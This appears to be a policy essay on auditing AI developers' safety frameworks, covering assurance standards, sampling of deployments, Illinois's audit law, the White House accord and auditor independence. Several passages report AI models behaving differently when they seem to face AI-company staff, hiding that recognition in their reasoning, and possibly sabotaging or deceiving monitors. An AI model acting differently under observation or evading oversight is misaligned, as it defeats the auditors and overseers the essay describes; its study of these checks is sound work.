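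If Anthropic's scope turned out to include training, the certificate would be decent evidence that the company manages the risks of training as the standard requires. It would not show that the company's risk criteria are strict, that its tests can detect a dangerous ability, or that any particular safety commitment is still in force. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally about a year after announcing the certificate, and nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 stops a certified company from doing so, provided it manages the change properly.

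### What an audit of a safety framework would test

An audit of a safety framework would start from the company's own commitments instead of a general standard. For each control, the auditor would test three things:

- *Design:* would the control reduce the risk if everyone followed it?
- *Existence:* has the company actually put it in place?
- *Operating effectiveness:* did it work throughout the period?

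The swimming pool's lifeguard rota could fail any of these tests. If the rota leaves the deep end unwatched, its design is bad. If the rota is good but the council never hired any lifeguards, the control does not exist. If the council hired them but they went home early on hot August afternoons, the control did not operate effectively. An inspector who visited one morning in May could discover the first two failures but not the third.

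Auditors of information security make the same distinction. In a SOC 2 Type I report, they give an opinion on the design of a company's controls on a particular date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Anthropic lists both types among its credentials for commercial products. These reports are mainly about protecting customers' data, but they show that an AI developer can accommodate auditors testing its controls over many months.

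Outsiders who have only the published framework, as SaferAI's scorers did, can judge design, and often only roughly.

### Criteria that two auditors would read the same way

An auditor can only test a claim against criteria. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, requires these criteria to be reliable, meaning that different auditors would reach reasonably consistent conclusions from the same evidence. Some commitments in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy meet this condition, and others do not.

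| Commitment | Evidence | Would two auditors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates | Yes |
| Share the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees | Access records | Yes |
| Send the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust | Two dates | Yes, when an outside review takes place |
| Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Staff time, test records | Probably not |
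| Get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted" | The decisions of four named parties | Yes on whether any of them decided that it was; perhaps not on whether they were right |

In its commitment on "significantly redacted" reports, Anthropic defines the phrase by what a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, but leaves the judgement to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An auditor could seemingly apply the definition, but Anthropic has complied if none of these four considers a report significantly redacted, even if every outside researcher disagrees.

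Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy, published in October 2024, gives an idea of what a compliance auditor might find. Anthropic reported four lapses:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the test tasks specified for autonomy without updating the policy, which was arguably required.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests.
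- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

An auditor could have found the late tests by checking dates, but would have needed to know how to test a language model to notice the missing techniques. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between tests to six months, so an auditor applying the new wording would not have objected to the same timing.

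The audits planned in Washington also have an immediate problem with criteria. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are to hire safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but the standards for their internal controls are not due until January. This timing does little harm if the auditors wait for the standards before they start testing. If they start earlier, they will have to use each company's own wording as the criteria.

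### Reasonable and limited assurance

Professional auditors usually offer one of two levels of confidence. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then states that, in its opinion, the company did what it claims in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the company did not do what it claims in all material respects.

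Neither limited nor reasonable assurance is a guarantee. The two conclusions look similar in a press release, but an auditor giving limited assurance has examined less and is therefore less likely to have noticed a problem. A company that reports having "received assurance" on its safety framework should say which kind.

### Auditing one claim

Fenwick, another invented developer, states in its safety framework, "People independent of the development team review our safeguards before each deployment." Fenwick deployed models 40 times last year, and a regulator wants reasonable assurance that the statement was true all year.

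The auditor and Fenwick first have to agree on what the words mean. They might use these definitions. A reviewer is independent if they did not build the model or its safeguards, do not report to the head of development, and have no bonus that depends on the launch. A deployment is any release to outsiders, any large-scale use inside the company, or any major update to either. A review counts only if the reviewer saw the test results and signed before the first user had access. If Fenwick objects that it never promised all this, its sentence was too vague to audit, and it should add the definitions to the framework.

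| Test | Records | Interviews | Re-tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Review procedure, organisation chart, rules on who can overrule a reviewer | Head of the review team | None needed | Reviewers get the test results an hour before launch |
| Existence | Names and job descriptions of reviewers, the full file on one recent deployment | The people who handled that deployment | Try to release a model in a test environment without a reviewer's signature | The release software lets it through |
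| Operating effectiveness | For each deployment examined: release log, signed review, both time stamps, staff records for that date | Reviewers and developers, separately | Repeat some of the reviewers' tests on the same version of the model | A reviewer signed two days after the launch |

The most important record is the list of deployments. If the review team supplies it, the list may contain only the deployments the team knew about and reviewed. The auditor should build the list independently from release software, customer billing and the logs of the computers that run the models.

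Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people. In the interviews, the auditor could usefully ask Fenwick's reviewers when they last requested a change. If they approved all 40 deployments without requesting any, the work might have been excellent, but the auditor would want to know how long each review took.

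The re-tests catch reviews that took place but were inadequate. They can also show whether Fenwick released the model that the reviewers approved, since a developer may adjust a model or its filters between the review and the launch.

### The trouble with samples

Examining one deployment properly takes time, so the auditor might pick 10 of the 40 at random. Suppose that Fenwick in fact skipped the review four times. The chance that all four are among the 30 deployments that the auditor did not pick is

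(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

So the auditor has a 30% chance of finding nothing wrong, even though Fenwick broke its promise in one deployment out of ten. For other samples, the table gives the chance of missing every skipped review.

| Deployments examined | 1 of 40 skipped | 4 of 40 skipped | 8 of 40 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 30% | 8% |
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
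| 30 | 25% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A clean sample of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. If Fenwick had skipped nine reviews, nearly a quarter of the total, a random sample of ten would still miss all nine about 5% of the time. The auditor therefore could not rule out nine skipped reviews at the usual 95% confidence level.

The auditor should compare the time stamps for all 40 deployments, which might take a day or two, and sample only for the expensive work of repeating tests. Financial auditors can sample because a bank has millions of transactions and a few errors rarely matter. Here there are only 40 deployments, Fenwick's claim is about *each* of them, and a single skipped review could involve the most dangerous model of the year.

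The formula also assumes that the auditor picks deployments at random and that Fenwick cannot tamper with the files. A company is most likely to skip a review when it is in a hurry, for instance because a competitor has just released something, so the auditor can add rushed launches to the sample. If Fenwick learns the sample a week in advance, it can write the missing reviews in that time. The auditor should therefore copy the records before naming the deployments.

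### Outside reviews so far

No outside review of whether a developer complied with its safety framework appears to be public. Anthropic's policy provides for such a review roughly once a year but does not commit the company to publishing the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that OpenAI's 2025 framework provided for outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but not to audit whether the company followed the framework.

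The closest example is a series of reviews by METR, the non-profit that first proposed safety frameworks, of Anthropic's own risk assessments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report for both reviews.

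In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

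This is a good example of what an outsider with access can contribute. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published separate reviews of the original and the expected revision so readers could see what had changed. However, METR reviewed the report's argument rather than Anthropic's compliance. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures might have passed the original report, since the policy calls for a risk analysis and the report contained one.

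Such reviews are also mostly optional. Anthropic's policy requires one only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

### Proposed levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much work went into an audit. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion. It does not mean the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible. The table applies the levels to Fenwick. The costs are the paper's loose estimates, with very high uncertainty.

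| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude about Fenwick | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system, some internal documents | Nothing in Fenwick's account of this release looks wrong | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; decision records, interviews across several teams, partial access to the workings of models | Independent reviews took place for the deployments examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
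| 3, high | Several years; access to everything, with continuous monitoring | No major deployment went ahead without a review | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, surprise inspections | The same, even if Fenwick was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

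Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading few. They count METR's first review of Anthropic among the earliest level 1 audits, though they concede that some other fields wouldn't call work at this level an audit. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 not yet feasible.

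The regulator that wants reasonable assurance about Fenwick's whole year needs at least level 2, because at level 1 the auditor would rely largely on Fenwick's own account. Even level 2 would not be enough if the auditor examined only a sample of time stamps.

Brundage and colleagues also warn about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers apply the finding to the whole. An audit of Fenwick's best-known product could be entirely favourable while its researchers use a more capable model internally with fewer restrictions. A correct finding can also go out of date within days if Fenwick loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption fails. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives much weaker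 protection against outdated findings, because the certifier may not look again for a year.

### Whether the science is ready

The main technical objection to auditing safety frameworks is that nobody knows how to test the models well enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

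Models may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models adapt to whoever they appear to be talking to. They kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples of ordinary use would reveal new problems before they cause harm.

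This objection would be close to decisive if auditors had to certify that a model is safe, but much of what developers promise concerns people and paperwork. Checking whether Fenwick's reviewers were independent and signed before the launch does not require solving any open problem in AI, and an accountant could do most of it. The same goes for checking whether Anthropic published a report on time or OpenAI explained a change to its framework within 30 days. Auditors could start on these claims now, and doing so would show them which commitments are too vague to test.

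However, Fenwick's reviewers could be independent, punctual and conscientious and still approve a dangerous model because the test results were misleading. A clean audit of the process would then make a bad decision look sound. Auditors may also come to focus on whatever is easiest to check, and Fenwick could encourage this by filling its framework with deadlines and signatures.

METR's review in May suggests that auditors can usefully do more than check signatures, even if they don't certify safety. METR did not need a mature science of evaluation to see that a survey was too small or that someone had miscounted an answer. An auditor could likewise check whether Fenwick's reviewers had enough evidence for what they signed, without claiming to know how dangerous the model is.

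The audit report then has to be worded just as modestly. Brundage and colleagues note that in financial auditing, the public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors claim much less. An honest report on Fenwick might state that 36 of its 40 deployments had an independent review beforehand, name the four that did not, and give no opinion on whether any of the models was safe.

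## Who should check, and on what terms

If Fenwick chose the auditor, pays its fee and will decide next year whether to keep it, the auditor has a reason to treat Fenwick's four skipped reviews as minor and may not report them.

Governments can check a developer's claims in five broad ways, which the table lists starting with the weakest. Its cost figures for private audits are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

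| Option | What the checker sees | Cost | Independence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the published framework | Only what the developer publishes | Days or weeks of staff time | Full | A false claim looks the same as a true one |
| Demand records and explanations | What the developer sends | A small expert staff | Full, but the developer selects the evidence | Selective answers, and too few staff to question them |
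| Audit by a firm the developer hires | What the contract or the law allows | $300,000 to several million dollars a year | Weak, because the developer chooses and pays | Narrow scope, soft wording, a developer that shops around |
| Audit by a firm the government licenses or assigns | What the law allows | The same, plus a regulator to supervise the firms | Stronger, if the government controls appointment and payment | Too few firms, or a licence that is easy to get |
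| Examination by the government itself | What the law allows, possibly including the models | A permanent specialist staff | Free of the developer's money, but not of politics | Examiners who know too little, or arbitrary decisions |

A reader of Fenwick's framework learns only that the company promised independent reviews. A regulator that asks for the signed reviews may receive 36 and never find out that there were 40 deployments. An auditor hired by Fenwick can compare the reviews with the release logs, if its contract gives it access to the logs, but might conclude that Fenwick "substantially" kept its promise because it did so 90% of the time. A government-assigned auditor would find the same gaps and wouldn't depend on Fenwick's goodwill for its next job. A government examiner could also order Fenwick to stop deploying models, if the law allowed it.

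Even with more access, all five checkers could truthfully report that Burwell, the invented developer that accepts up to an even chance of a million deaths, follows its framework. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, therefore separates two kinds of assurance. *Compliance assurance* checks whether a developer follows its own framework, and *adequacy assurance* checks whether the framework is good enough. An examiner can fail Burwell on adequacy only if someone has set a minimum for frameworks to meet.

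### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is the first American law to require audits of large AI developers. The state's Senate voted for it 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither requires an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

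From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it meets its safety duties. Developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The audit also covers a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

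Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole act, but the act's wording is narrower. The duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could leave both out.

The auditor checks the developer against the requirements of the section and the developer's own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to follow Map 1.5, the auditor has to look for a documented risk tolerance. The Illinois audit is therefore the first legal check on whether a developer's claims about standards are true. But the auditor has no criterion for judging whether the tolerance is reasonable, so Burwell would pass the audit.

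The audit's method must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for assurance work in general, but not for AI safety. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

The act's independence rules bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the results. The auditor must disclose in its report any conflicts of interest and how it manages them. But the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it after an unwelcome report. The act doesn't require auditor rotation or a licence, and it doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. It also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, although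 professional auditing standards might.

The terms on access are better, since the auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. "Materials" clearly includes documents, but it is less clear whether an auditor could insist on interviewing staff or testing a model. Interviews and re-tests catch failures that documents don't show. The developer can make the auditor work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later.

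In its report, the auditor must:

- state whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and possible improvements;
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to do their jobs;
- list the people who did the audit, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw.

The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

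The state sees little more than the public. The developer sends the redacted version to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and may still redact the report if they ask for access. The act exempts unredacted reports from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, but it does not require developers to hand them over. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the Attorney General could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

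A developer that skips the audit faces the act's usual penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a thorough audit could cost more than that. Few large companies would openly break the law to save money, but many might look for a cheap auditor, and the act does little to stop them.

### The White House accord

Six companies made a similar promise to the federal government on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. (Later reports name Musk's company as SpaceX.) The accord has four layers:

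- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

This is close to the division of responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice, and a company that did all this would have better governance than most of those SaferAI scored in 2025. But the accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

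The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced several. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies promise only that they "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

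The auditor's job has also become less clear. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls were working. The December statement has the companies form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Testing controls is ordinary audit work, while monitoring a model is a continuous technical task that a company would normally do itself. An auditor that did the monitoring would have to judge its own work.

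The best-known criticism comes from Desai (2026), the head of a firm that sells such audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai argues that the accord requires independent assessment without specifying who is qualified to do it, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same requirement with audits of very different rigour. For example, a developer might hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks, and publish a favourable report that customers mistake for an assessment of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, published methods, and an independent check on the quality of assessors' work.

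Schellman would gain from these rules, since it is already accredited and many possible rivals are not. It also certified Anthropic, one of the six signatories, to ISO/IEC 42001. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary from inside the audit trade, is more open about the commercial motive, arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Self-interest is a good reason to doubt whether accreditation is the right remedy, but it doesn't weaken Desai's description of the gap, which readers can check against the accord's terms.

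The companies could fill much of the gap without waiting for the government. Each could publish its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the criteria, the fee and any other business between the two firms. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They may use these meetings to write common terms for audits, but then the companies under audit would be writing the criteria.

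### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Plants there with high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help.

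They took 473 plants and randomly assigned about half to the new arrangement for two years. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new arrangement:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

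The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors chosen by the plants reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the worst polluters.

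This is strong evidence that auditors skew their findings when clients control their income, and that changing the terms can fix much of the problem. But the researchers changed several terms together, so the main results don't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the higher pay for accuracy.

Three differences limit how far the result applies to AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure a plant's pollution again and compare it with a limit the government had already set. A second auditor could repeat some parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a reviewer signed before a launch, but two competent people may disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. With six developers and three qualified firms, each developer would soon know all the possible auditors, so random assignment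 would do less to keep the auditors independent. Finally, audits in Gujarat were cheap and routine, while an AI auditor would get much more public attention, which might make it more careful about its reputation.

The experiment shows that Illinois's main protections, the bans on financial interests and on fees that depend on the result, may be too weak. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to please a factory even without shares in it or a bonus for a clean report, because they hoped to be hired again. The experiment does not show that auditors hired by AI companies will lie.

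### Licensing and assigning auditors

Some legislators have proposed regulating the auditors as well as the developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. In 2026, Virginia's legislators took up HB 797, a bill on independent verifiers. All three bills are separate from the state laws on frontier developers that are already in force or due to start. Of those laws, only Illinois's requires audits.

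The defence in SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. A company will pay well for approval that protects it in court, while people harmed by the model bear the consequences of any leniency. Desai's accreditation and AB 1405's register would make the worst auditors easier to exclude, but neither would change who hires and pays the rest.

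ARI's plan goes further than any of these. The federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and update them regularly, without ever allowing lower margins of safety than before. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Some readers might take it for a plan for private verifiers, but ARI thinks no healthy market for these exists yet and has the government do all the examining at first:

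1. In phase one, government examiners check every developer. Some test the models, while others inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps permanent teams at the largest American banks.
2. In phase two, an accredited private firm examines each area of risk as well. The developer chooses the firm.
3. In phase three, two accredited firms examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

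Work on a given area moves to the next phase only after an official certifies, against fixed criteria, that enough competent firms exist. The government conducts a share of the examinations in every phase so that its staff don't lose their skills. Only the government may decide whether a framework is adequate or impose penalties.

ARI's rules on money and staff resemble the Gujarat arrangement. Developers pay into a regulator-run fund that pays the auditors. Auditors rotate, none may earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and staff face limits on moving between auditors and developers. If two auditors of the same developer reach very different conclusions, the regulator investigates. A favourable report never protects a developer from being sued, so developers have less to gain from a lenient auditor than under SB 813.

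| | Illinois | White House accord | ARI's plan, final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer chooses one, the government the other |
| How the money reaches the auditor | Directly from the developer | Directly from the developer | Through a fund run by the regulator |
| Criteria | The act and the developer's framework | Each company's internal standards, due in January 2027 | The developer's framework |
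| Who judges whether the framework is adequate | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | The government |
| Penalty for refusing an audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Set by statute |

In principle, the regulator in ARI's plan could reject Burwell's risk tolerance. But ARI wants developers to state their thresholds as model behaviour or test results, as most frameworks already do, and does not ask for a probability of harm. The government would still have to work out what level of capability, with what safeguards, makes a catastrophe too likely. The NIST and ISO documents offer little help with that.

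### Trusting first or examining first

A group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, is more patient. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the approach of California's SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then verify the claims. The group argues that regulating too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring disclosure now gives legislators better evidence for stricter rules later.

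This makes sense for methods that change every few months. But California has done much more on "trust" than on "verify". SB 53 provides for incident reports and protects whistleblowers, but it requires no audits. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers. It also identifies the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape the law's effects for years. An auditor can do little with a framework too vague to violate, so the level of detail will partly determine whether later verification is possible.

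Both plans would let officials start checking compliance, and both leave room for companies' technical expertise. They disagree mainly about whether anyone knows enough to set a minimum for frameworks now. ARI's strongest argument is that a company that can revise its own commitments at will is not subject to a standard. Carnegie's strongest argument is that a minimum written in 2026 may cover the wrong risks by 2028. Regular updates would partly address Carnegie's concern if the regulator made them quickly enough.

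The federal government already examines some models itself. Latham & Watkins report that an executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to ARI, the administration now regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If so, direct examination can be powerful without being accountable. Developers can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they had a quarrel with its developer.

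Several proposals in Congress would put federal oversight of AI into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Secrecy

Developers object that each outside examiner given access to sensitive information adds some risk of a leak. A stolen copy of a model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival and could let criminals remove every safeguard. A detailed account of how a model helps with biological weapons would be dangerous in itself.

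The usual way to protect sensitive information during an audit is to control how auditors work. Illinois lets developers insist on review at their own offices, and Anthropic has given METR unredacted risk reports without any known leak. Most of what an auditor needs is less sensitive than the model weights. For example, an auditor can check whether Fenwick's reviewers signed before each launch by looking at names and times, without access to the model.

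That deals with theft better than with concealment. A developer that chooses the redactions could black out an embarrassing finding and call it a trade secret. Illinois requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, but the state may have no complete copy to check against. A better rule would give the regulator the full report and list facts that a developer may never redact, such as the scope of the audit and the numbers of cases examined and failures found. Disclosing that four of 40 deployments had no review, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon.

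### A shortage of auditors

The Illinois law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expect this to rule out many candidates at first. Traditional auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while researchers who do may have no audit experience or may lack the independence the act requires. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* is more hopeful, arguing that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary skills, though the six companies in the White House accord have less than four weeks.

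Mixed teams of technical evaluators and professional auditors should do the checking. Desai also favours this, because evaluators understand how models behave and can be attacked, while auditors know how to test controls and evidence. She cites a new service that combines an established security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A mixed team could audit procedural claims now and leave judgements about dangerous capabilities to the few people able to make them.

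The government would also face this shortage if it did the checking, because it has to recruit from the same small group of experts and usually pays less. ARI wants special hiring and pay rules, perhaps through a national laboratory. ARI believes the government can maintain enough expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously as the number of companies and risks grows. The EU's small AI Office will be an early test of this.

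### Cost

An audit costs little relative to the revenue of the largest developers. A company only just covered by the Illinois law has annual revenue of $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and continuous monitoring at $5 million a year would cost 1%. The share could be higher under ARI's plan, which sets a minimum for training costs but not for revenue. A new company that had spent $100 million on training and sold nothing yet would find $5 million harder to pay, though that is only 5% of what it spent on training.

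Direct government examination needs a different source of money. From January 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its act, and a national regulator could do the same. A levy would also prevent developers from bargaining with their examiners over fees, though they could still lobby legislators to keep the levy low. A low levy would limit how many examiners the regulator could hire.

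Developers may worry most about the delay and staff time that audits involve. An auditor who interviews the people running safety tests takes them away from the tests. That is a good reason for several states not to each demand a separate audit of the same facts. Illinois's provision for accepting equivalent federal audits would help once such audits exist.

### Capture

A checker is captured when it comes to serve the company it checks. The cause is usually money for private auditors, as in Gujarat, and more often familiarity or the hope of a better-paid job for government examiners. According to the Carnegie report's authors' page, one member of its writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these ties, and they don't show that it is biased. But the field is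 so small that a regulator would have trouble finding experts with no past or future connection to a developer.

Strict rules against capture also worsen the shortage. Suppose the law covers six developers that pay equal fees, and no auditor may get more than 25% of its revenue from any one of them. (ARI proposes a cap but gives no figure.) A specialist firm with no other business would need at least four of the six as clients. If each developer hired one firm for everything, the market would have room for only one such specialist.

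The final phase of ARI's plan would leave more room for specialist firms. Two firms would examine each developer in each of five areas of risk, making 12 examinations per area, enough for three specialist firms with four clients each. A large accounting firm with thousands of other clients would meet the cap easily, so a low cap would favour generalists over the people who know most about AI models. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which is sensible, but protection would then be weakest in the early years, when there are fewest firms.

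Repeat checks, the part of the Gujarat experiment that depends least on having many auditors, would help in those years. A regulator could redo a random tenth of the auditors' work, choosing the sample only after they had filed their reports. Under ARI's final phase, that would be six of the 60 examinations each year. If an auditor had slanted its findings in four of the 60, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one of those four would be redone. If the penalty were loss of accreditation, that risk might be enough to keep the auditor honest, at least about facts that a second examiner can check.

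## Whether following a standard makes a developer safer

An honest auditor could confirm that a developer meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without learning whether its models have become any less likely to cause a catastrophe. Getting from alignment to safety takes an argument with four premises:

- Standards record practices that reduce harm.
- Those practices also work for the most capable AI models.
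- A developer that claims alignment adopts them in substance, and not just on paper.
- Adopting them lowers risk by more than it adds through lost attention and delay.

No published study appears to have tested this argument on AI developers, and there are too few developers for statistics to help much. But other industries have had certified standards and voluntary codes for decades, and researchers have compared the companies that adopted them with those that did not.

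### Whether the practices reduce harm

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001 and has a much longer record, dating from 1996. To get a certificate, a facility reviews its environmental practices, assigns responsibilities and plans how to correct problems, but the standard sets no limit on pollution.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulates as major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the study accounted for each facility's past emissions and legal record. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also by Potoski and Prakash, studied nearly 3,700 facilities and found that certification reduced the time they spent in breach of government regulations. The two researchers had no direct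 evidence of the reason, but they guess that outside audits discourage deliberate violations and that the management system catches those that come from ignorance.

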